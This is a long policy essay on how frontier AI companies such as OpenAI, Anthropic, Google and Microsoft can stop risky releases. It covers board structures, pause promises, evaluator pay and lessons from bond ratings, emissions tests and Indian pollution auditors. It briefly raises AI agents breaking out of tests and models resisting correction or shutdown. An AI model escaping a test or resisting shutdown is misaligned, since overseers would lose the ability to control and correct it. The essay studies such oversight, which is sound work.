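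The Trust's majority on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The founders' share is due to end once enough of them have left. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of it in any one year.

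### Google, Microsoft and the test in India

Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI unit have no outside trust or nonprofit above them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Google's February 2025 safety framework made internal councils, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving plans to handle dangerous capabilities. Google's management appoints their members and can replace them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes in its parent company, Alphabet. There is no publicly known case of one of Google's internal councils blocking a release that senior executives wanted.

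Being part of a larger firm can make it easier to delay a release for safety, because companies like Google and Microsoft have other income and can survive a late model. But the firm's search or office-software division may need the model by a certain date, and that division's leaders may outrank the model's reviewers.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India without the board's approval. This version used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. When the New York Times reported the test in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had involved any OpenAI model. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 in small trials, and that the board had reviewed these only afterwards.

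OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. No executive had mentioned it at the meeting. The safety board was supposed to have a veto, but Microsoft had the model on its own computers and could start a test without asking. A technical lock like Control Room's would have been harder to bypass, but Control Room covers only OpenAI's research machines, not a partner's.

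In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without its employees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same difficulty if it ever replaced directors to stop a popular launch.

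Microsoft has since published rules for its models as well as for its managers. A draft code from September 2026 forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, but Microsoft still decides who may give a stop order.

### Promises to pause

A company can also promise to stop if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. This helps anyone with the power to delay a release, because they can point to a published rule instead of arguing each case from scratch. The two leading developers have both qualified their promises, citing competition as the reason.

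In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

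The argument is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already get a powerful hacking tool from a rival, withholding a similar one prevents less harm, so Δp in the waiting rule is smaller. But a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test. Applied to that danger, the clause would let one company use another's carelessness to excuse its own. Several companies with similar clauses could also keep lowering their standards in response to one another, each staying slightly safer than the worst. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. It promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause, provided it keeps that promise.

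In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause training or deployment, whatever its competitors did, if its safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

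That condition makes some sense, because a leader loses less by waiting than a company that is behind. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it leads and whether the risk is significant, so an internal reviewer has weaker grounds for objecting than under the old promise. thezvi sees the same attitude in the prospectus. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only together with the industry, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up AI research.

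On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so although they evidently thought Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, they are very unlikely to have agreed on what it should do instead.

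The best answer to this criticism is that a company would be right to break a promise if keeping it would make the world more dangerous, so such a promise has little value. Anthropic has also acted cautiously without being obliged to, as when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

This answer is more convincing about the old commitment's wording than about what replaced it. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves far less than a common rule would, but it still lowers the risk noticeably, so Kaplan's claim that it helps nobody goes too far. Companies that would slow down if they expected their rivals to do the same also need assurance in advance. A promise can provide that, but a delay announced after the fact gives them no assurance about the next model. Anthropic could have promised to pause if its main rivals made the same promise. That would have met its objection to stopping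 alone and still bound its managers once the others agreed.

### Applying a test to each company

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish real authority to stop a system from a description of a process. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system early enough to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act.

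A company that claims someone inside it can stop a release should name that person, because naming only a committee or job title can leave no individual accountable. It should also say when the arrangement took effect and publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should show that someone has used this power or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

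| Who holds the power | Named owner | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Kolter chairs it, but the committee decides | September 2024, with outside terms from October 2025 | Two formal requests for delay | Used to delay, no permanent veto known |
| OpenAI's Control Room | None known | November 2026 | 35 seconds, but no count of jobs stopped | No independent test known |
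| Anthropic's executives | Dario Amodei announced the delays | Training delayed from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Used |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees are named but act together | In stages from 2023 | No count of decisions challenged | Not known to have stopped a release |
| Google DeepMind's councils | None known | In the February 2025 framework | None known | No use known |
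| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | None known | Before the India test | None known | Bypassed in 2022 |

Of the bodies at least partly separate from management, OpenAI's committee comes closest to passing. The number of models it has delayed is weak evidence, though, because the figure emerged from a lawsuit and OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why. Executives at both companies have stopped work more visibly, but they are also responsible for revenue. Their willingness to stop depends on their judgement, which may change with the company's finances or a new chief executive.

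The test has limits that Rosenbacke and colleagues partly acknowledge. A company could name a junior employee to take the blame, or stop some trivial jobs to improve its figures. They warn against using the number of stops as a score, since many stops may mean either alert reviewers or sloppy work earlier on. They think the most revealing figure is how many decisions changed after an objection, before a stop was necessary. They concede that governance theory does not prove their proposals would work.

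The case for insisting on a stop that someone has actually used draws on banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its broad powers over the bank. It never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A company's reviewers face a harder version of this problem, because the executives they would have to overrule may also control their careers.

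As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company to publish who can stop training, a release or a running agent, who can override that person, and who must be told of the override. They also want companies to record each important decision in writing before acting on it, along with the objections and the reasons for rejecting them. The public would see a summary, but the names of objectors would stay confidential so that junior staff could refuse without harming their careers. A company could do all this without slowing its work or telling rivals how its models are built. If OpenAI had kept such a record in June 2026, it would include the name of whoever decided that the test could continue.

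## How should the people who judge safety be paid?

The people who can delay a release at an AI company usually own part of the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares when it went public, or nearly $44 million each on average. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that stakes this large could influence how staff approach safety decisions.

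Companies give employees shares so that they will stay and care whether the business succeeds. The shares usually vest, meaning employees come to own them over time and lose any unvested shares if they leave.

### What a warning could cost an evaluator

A hypothetical safety evaluator has 60,000 vested shares and will receive another 40,000 on 20 February. At $100 each, the shares are worth $10 million in total. In December, the evaluator finds a problem with a model and recommends holding it back.

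| What happens next | Loss on vested shares | Loss on unvested shares | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price falls 1% and the evaluator stays | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| The price falls 15% and the evaluator stays | $900,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million |
| The price falls 15% and the evaluator leaves before 20 February | $900,000 | $4 million | $4.9 million |

An ordinary delay should look more like the first row. A delay that cost a $1 trillion company about $2 billion would cost it only 0.2% of its value. The company's value would probably fall 15% only if investors decided that it had lost its lead or that its models had a deeper fault. The conflict of interest is therefore mild for a three-week delay and severe for a warning that might stop a whole line of products.

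Shares also give the evaluator a reason to be careful. Suppose the delay would lower the chance of a disaster from 5% to 2%, and a disaster would cut the share price by 60%. Waiting then saves the evaluator an expected 3% × 60% × $10 million, or $180,000. That is more than the loss in the first row but much less than the losses in the other two. An evaluator who stays gains financially from the delay only if it lowers the price by less than 1.8%. Like the company's own calculation, this one leaves out harm to people who own no shares.

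Evaluators could reduce their financial stake by selling shares, but companies limit sales. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. According to Financial Express, its executives may not hedge by making trades that pay off if the shares fall. Investors generally like hedging bans because they keep executives' wealth at risk along with investors' own. But the ban also removes one way for an executive who judges safety to reduce their conflict of interest.

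### The case for paying in cash

Some people concerned about AI risk have proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. The evaluator in the example would then lose nothing when the share price fell. The cash should be worth as much as the shares it replaces, because otherwise good researchers would have a financial reason to build models instead of testing them.

A large AI company could afford to pay its safety evaluators in cash instead of shares. If 50 evaluators each received $600,000 a year in shares, replacing those shares with cash would cost $30 million a year, less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. A company would need rules for researchers who move between testing and development, and for the executives who make the final deployment decision and own far more shares than any evaluator.

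Opponents of the proposal argue that shares make a warning more credible. If an evaluator stands to lose $1.5 million by recommending a delay and recommends it anyway, colleagues have reason to believe the evaluator is sincere. This could matter inside a company, where other employees would lose money too. It is less persuasive to outsiders, who often suspect that people with AI shares exaggerate the technology's dangers to make it sound powerful. The argument also applies only to warnings that evaluators give, and shares may discourage them from giving any.

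Separate pay could also isolate evaluators. Colleagues may be more willing to accept a costly decision from someone who shares the cost than from someone they see as an outside inspector. This worry is reasonable, but if a company stops a release only when its engineers like the evaluator, giving evaluators shares won't fix that problem. Rules fixed in advance would make the outcome depend less on who reports a result, though the evaluator's credibility will still matter when the result is ambiguous.

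Paying evaluators in cash removes the direct link between their recommendations and their wealth, but it doesn't make them independent. Managers can still refuse them a raise or dismiss them, and a company that runs out of money can't pay their salaries.

In a public exchange, a critic asked a researcher who was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character why he felt comfortable taking shares. The researcher agreed that the shares created a real conflict of interest, but said he also cared about what the money could do, including donations, his family's security and his freedom to choose later work. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave.

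An Anthropic employee replied that his own shares hardly affected his decisions. He had pledged half to charity, and thought his friends and surroundings biased him far more. Another participant objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. None of them could measure the effect, so the exchange shows only that thoughtful people disagree. Pledges also leave some of the conflict of interest in place, because a donor who hopes to give away more money still wants the share price to rise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that Anthropic's founders will give 80% of their shares to charity. A founder with more than $20 billion would still keep over $4 billion.

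Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026 after four months, two months before any would have vested (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His post about AI's dangers drew more than 115 million views, though nobody can tell how much giving up the shares contributed to that.

The sacrifice is evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a conflict of interest. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes him as a pretraining researcher, so his case provides little evidence about how shares affect people who are responsible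 for approving models.

### Deferred pay and clawback in banking

Banks have more experience with this problem. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, a banker could collect a bonus for a deal that went wrong years later. Regulators responded by making banks hold back some of the money. Bank Underground's *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019) describes UK rules that required banks to defer at least 40% of affected bankers' variable pay for three to seven years. A bank could cancel a deferred bonus before it vested (malus) or, for seven to ten years after the award, take back money it had already paid (clawback).

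*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) tested these ideas in a laboratory. Participants who earned a bonus for gains but faced no penalty for losses chose riskier investments. Malus and a cap on bonuses both reduced risk-taking, but much less when participants had to reach a target to earn a bonus. An AI company could have the same problem if it threatened to cancel bonuses after an accident but still paid them only for meeting a launch date.

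*Does bonus cap curb risk taking?*, by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, also found in a follow-up experiment with 253 participants that people took greater risks when their bonus depended on beating their peers. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a similar incentive, because their shares may gain value when the company overtakes a rival. But choosing investments in an experiment is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe, and the participants had far less money at stake than these employees.

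Evidence from real banks is thinner. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* reports a study of six large UK banks that found some evidence that deferral raised bankers' total pay, apparently because employees want compensation for waiting. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Effect of Unlimiting Bankers’ Incentive Pay on Bank’s Risk Profile* that neither side in the debate about restricting bankers' pay had direct empirical evidence. US regulators haven't settled the question either. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some agency leaders wanted general principles and others wanted strict, specific rules.

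People can avoid clawback by keeping quiet about a problem until the deadline passes or by having somebody else sign the decision. Clawback can also penalize people for reporting problems. An evaluator who approved a model in March and finds a fault in June might lose last year's bonus by reporting it. An exemption for people who promptly report their own mistakes would help. City AM's *Bank of England* reports a warning on the central bank's blog that poorly designed clawbacks can even encourage risk-taking.

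For safety evaluators, the form of deferred pay matters as much as the length of the deferral. If a company held back an evaluator's shares for seven years, the evaluator's wealth would depend on the share price for that whole time. Deferred cash that the evaluator would lose only for concealing or ignoring a danger avoids this problem.

A large US bank holding company must also have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, as Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* explains. Federal rules require the bank to pay that officer in a way consistent with an objective assessment of its risks. AI evaluators have no equivalent rule.

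Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, rated the strength of US banks' risk management, partly by how much the chief risk officer earned compared with the chief executive. Banks with stronger controls had lower overall risk between 2000 and 2008, even after the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk officers, although the researchers tried to account for this. The result still suggests that AI companies shouldn't make evaluators independent by giving them low-paid, junior jobs.

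### Paying for fewer accidents

Factories, construction firms and oil companies have often paid bonuses for low accident rates. These bonuses are meant to make workers and managers more careful, but people can also earn them by not recording accidents.

Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters about injury reporting for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. The survey otherwise found little connection between reporting and reward schemes, so the evidence that punishment hides injuries is stronger than the evidence that bonuses do. *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (1999), by Pransky, Snyder and colleagues, covers three industrial sites where managers aimed for no reported injuries. Fewer than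 5% of the workers surveyed had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although more than 85% had symptoms. Some didn't report because they feared reprisals, and others because they thought pain was a normal part of the job.

Safety bonuses can reward the wrong thing even when incidents are counted honestly. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its rate of recorded incidents and their potential severity, and paid executives bonuses based partly on that record. After a public outcry, the executives donated the safety portion to a fund for the victims' families. Transocean had applied its formula as designed, but the formula gave too little weight to a single catastrophe.

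If an AI company paid evaluators for a low number of incidents, they could classify a model's misbehaviour as a harmless error, and a year with few small failures would be weak evidence about the chance of a large one. Paying for each fault found, as companies do in bug bounties, rewards evaluators for reporting problems, but it can also encourage them to split one fault into several reports or look only for faults that are easy to find. A company could reduce this by hiding known faults in a test model and paying evaluators according to how many they caught. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly included pay for accurate reports.

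### Microsoft's security bonuses

Microsoft changed its executives' pay after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts in 2023. A government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

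Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half what the usual formula would have given him. But most of his pay came from shares, and his total pay still rose to about $79 million.

Microsoft hasn't published evidence that separates the effect of the bonuses from that of its other security work. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed, but one attack isn't enough to tell whether the bonuses worked. Leaders could game the measure by choosing easy milestones or finishing visible projects first. The bonus rewards progress on security, so a leader who reports a serious weakness and misses a target while fixing it is rewarded for the report only if the board gives credit for it.

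### What AI pay plans reward now

Few companies include AI in executive pay. Pearl Meyer's *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company’s Strategy* (2026) reviewed the pay disclosures of 2,500 companies and found that 65 did. Of those, 14%, or about nine companies, had an explicit AI measure. The rest included AI in broader goals or in a judgement of the executive's performance.

Most of these plans encourage companies to use AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, an earlier version of the review by Haggerty, describes an industrial company that replaced an environmental, social and governance goal with a measure of AI adoption worth about 5% of the bonus plan. Haggerty warns that such a measure can pay executives for installing tools that employees hardly use. A few plans mention governance or responsible use, and one executive's personal goals include setting rules for AI and managing its risks. Pearl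 Meyer suggests that developers of frontier models could base pay on technical progress, platform performance or keeping important staff, but it doesn't suggest a safety measure for them.

The Straits Times reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has promised Elon Musk shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. Neither condition concerns AI safety.

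The reported conditions for Anthropic's executive shares also don't include a safety measure. The stock units the company granted executives in 2026 depended on the executives staying and the company going public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Anthropic wants these awards to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The company can recover executives' pay after it corrects its financial accounts, but releasing an unsafe model would not by itself allow it to do so.

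Anthropic pays the people who oversee its executives in different ways. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express. Starting in 2027, outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so shares will make up about three quarters of their basic pay. One of these directors, Vas Narasimhan, sits on the board's safety and risk committee and chairs its compensation committee. Those roles put him in a good position to connect bonuses with safety, but he will own shares himself.

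### Comparing the protections

| Protection | Effect on the conflict | How people could get round it | Does it pay for bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of shares | Ends the loss from a fall in price | Managers withhold raises or promotion | No, but it removes a penalty |
| Long vesting | Prolongs the conflict if the pay is in shares | Employees keep quiet until their shares vest | No |
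| Clawback | Makes a bad approval more expensive | Staff hide faults or pass the decision to others | No, and it may punish late discoveries |
| Safety veto over bonuses | Gives launch teams a reason to cooperate | Executives put pressure on whoever holds the veto | Only if the veto protects people who report problems |
| Protection from dismissal | Saves the job or the unvested shares | A poor performer raises a weak alarm to keep a job | No, but it removes the largest penalty |

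Cash pay and protection from dismissal suit evaluators, whose main task is to give an honest opinion. Clawbacks and bonus vetoes make more sense for the executives who decide on a launch, because they can ignore that opinion. Bank Director's *how boards can address compensation risk* recommends that bank boards ask whether the chief risk officer or risk committee has a say before the bank settles its bonuses. A safety veto would go further and let a safety officer or board committee block the bonus of an executive who had bypassed a review. No AI company is publicly known to have such a veto, so we can only guess at its effect.

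*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that a board calculate how a 90-day delay would affect cash and pay before it approves a launch. Directors would then know who stood to lose most from a delay and whether any of those people were judging the model. The board would also have time to adjust a bonus target so that staff didn't lose money for following the company's safety rules.

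Anthropic's executives Dario and Daniela Amodei would already each receive 24 months' salary and another 12 months of vesting on time-based shares if dismissed without cause or if they resigned for a good reason. The same vesting terms would let the evaluator in the example keep the 40,000 shares due in February, reducing the worst-case loss from $4.9 million to $1.5 million. The evaluator's contract would have to count the overruling of a formal safety objection as a good reason to resign. Someone outside the evaluator's management chain would also have to decide what counted as cause for dismissal, because a manager could otherwise describe an unwelcome warning as poor performance.

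## What happens when a firm pays or employs its own reviewer?

A firm can still fire a reviewer on a fixed salary, or stop hiring an outside one. Bond raters, car emissions testers, factory auditors and aircraft certifiers have often worked for someone who wanted a favourable answer. Researchers have measured how much this biases their judgement, and one experiment in India changed the arrangement to see whether their judgement would improve.

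### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA, the highest grade, to D, for a borrower in default. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. That business suffered once investors could cheaply photocopy a rating and pass it on, and in the early 1970s the agencies moved to issuer-pays, in which the party being rated chooses and pays the reviewer. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

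*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap between Moody's and S&P starting to charge issuers to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

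S&P's ratings rose on average by about 20% of a rating category, roughly as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The rise cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. In the published version of the paper, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), the increase appears only among bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had weaker credit, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

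This evidence comes from one agency's switch half a century ago. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, or issuers may have shared more private information with an agency they were paying. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, which counts against these explanations, but comparing two agencies doesn't show which was more accurate.

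Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, yet defaulted no less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for those firms' bonds than the ratings alone would have justified.

Returning to investor-paid ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Regulators often let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor may also want a generous rating on a risky bond with a high yield. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

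The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less over the following ten years. This is good evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in the right order, but not that they gave them the right grades. If AAA securities default 5% of the time and BBB securities 30%, the ranking is correct, but a pension fund that bought AAA expecting almost no defaults has still made a bad investment. Similarly, in a safety review, a company may correctly identify its riskiest model and still set the safety standard for release too low.

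### When Fitch became a serious rival

Politicians and regulators often proposed competition among rating agencies as a remedy for poor ratings. Competition increased when Fitch, long a minor agency, expanded through mergers. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used those differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded from 1995 to 2006.

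Where Fitch gained market share, its two rivals gave higher ratings. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the estimate fell to one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17.

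The ratings also became less informative, and bond prices matched them less closely. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe investments, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Ratings shopping, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and publishes only the best rating, is a poor explanation in the case of ordinary American corporate bonds, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all of them whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn instead think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would have protected.

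Fitch chose where to expand, so something else about those industries could have caused the change. Becker and Milbourn tested for this and found that Fitch's share didn't follow industry profits or borrowing. Financial accounts also predicted defaults as well as before in industries where Fitch was strong, so those firms hadn't become harder to judge. But in 2015, Bae, Kang and Wang found no evidence that competition inflated ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. The finding about competition is therefore less secure than the one about S&P's switch to issuer-pays.

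Becker and Milbourn's finding also may not apply everywhere. They cite research on insurance companies in which the arrival of a second rating agency made ratings more informative. They also note that competition seems to improve the work of stock analysts, who learn within months whether their forecasts were right and whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use them.

### An easier emissions test down the road

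New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private garages. The state also sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). Since garages couldn't compete on price, one way they could attract drivers was to make the test easier to pass.

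The test fee was a small part of what a garage could lose by failing a car. Drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and they also took their repairs elsewhere. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of their service and repair income after direct costs.

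The test reads faults stored in the car's computer, so a mechanic could pass a bad car by erasing them beforehand or by plugging the equipment into a healthy car of the same model. Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, looking for pass rates that the cars couldn't explain. They didn't observe anyone using these methods.

Each extra garage within a fifth of a mile was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that slightly more than one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Over four years, that adds up to about 39,000 extra passes. The true number may be larger, because the first nearby competitor had perhaps three times the average effect and drivers can travel much further than a fifth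 of a mile to find a lenient garage.

Several comparisons suggest that garages were competing on leniency:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and electricity companies, didn't pass more cars when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- Nearly all of the effect came from cars built before 2001. The rules let those cars take the test with more of their internal checks incomplete, which made it easier to hide erased faults.
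- An extra neighbour raised the pass rate about four times as much at garages in their first year as at established ones. New garages had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year.
- Competition had no clear effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that competition caused the leniency, because the garages' locations weren't random. Mechanics in busy areas might also learn tricks from one another. But any such explanation would have to account for why the tricks hardly affected newer cars, luxury cars or an organisation's own fleet.

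In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. These measures evidently didn't remove the incentive, perhaps because auditing a garage on one day reveals little about thousands of tests on other days.

### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting factories to hire environmental auditors since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though an audit firm could serve a factory for no more than three years in a row, and the state could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

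Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The state's pollution regulator approved the plan and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

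For the factories in the new system, the researchers changed the auditor's position in four steps:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't replace it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. This covered the cost of doing the work properly and left a small profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent technical colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, at the same spot in the factory and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
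4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat the readings at some factories under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit.

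The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Extra income alone can't explain it either, because a firm that earned more from the scheme could have spent the money on better audits everywhere.

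Factories then polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories strongly influenced the result, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

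The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. Accurate reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them, and the worst polluters faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against factories just above the limit.

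The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and rechecks together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. They had too few factories to test each change alone, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without rechecks, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. Even with rechecks, an auditor who needs the factory's business next year still has a reason to be lenient.

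The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy, which started later than the rest of the scheme, is weaker. Reported pollution at the factories in the scheme had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the other factories. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, and something else could have changed between the two years.

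Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of around $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade if auditors had time to start colluding with the engineers who checked them.

The rechecks in this design would suit AI well, because a second team can run the same test on exactly the same model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But AI safety tests often lack the clear pass mark that Gujarat's auditors had, so rechecks would catch a reviewer who misreported a test more easily than one who interpreted an accurate result too leniently.

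### Boeing's certifiers

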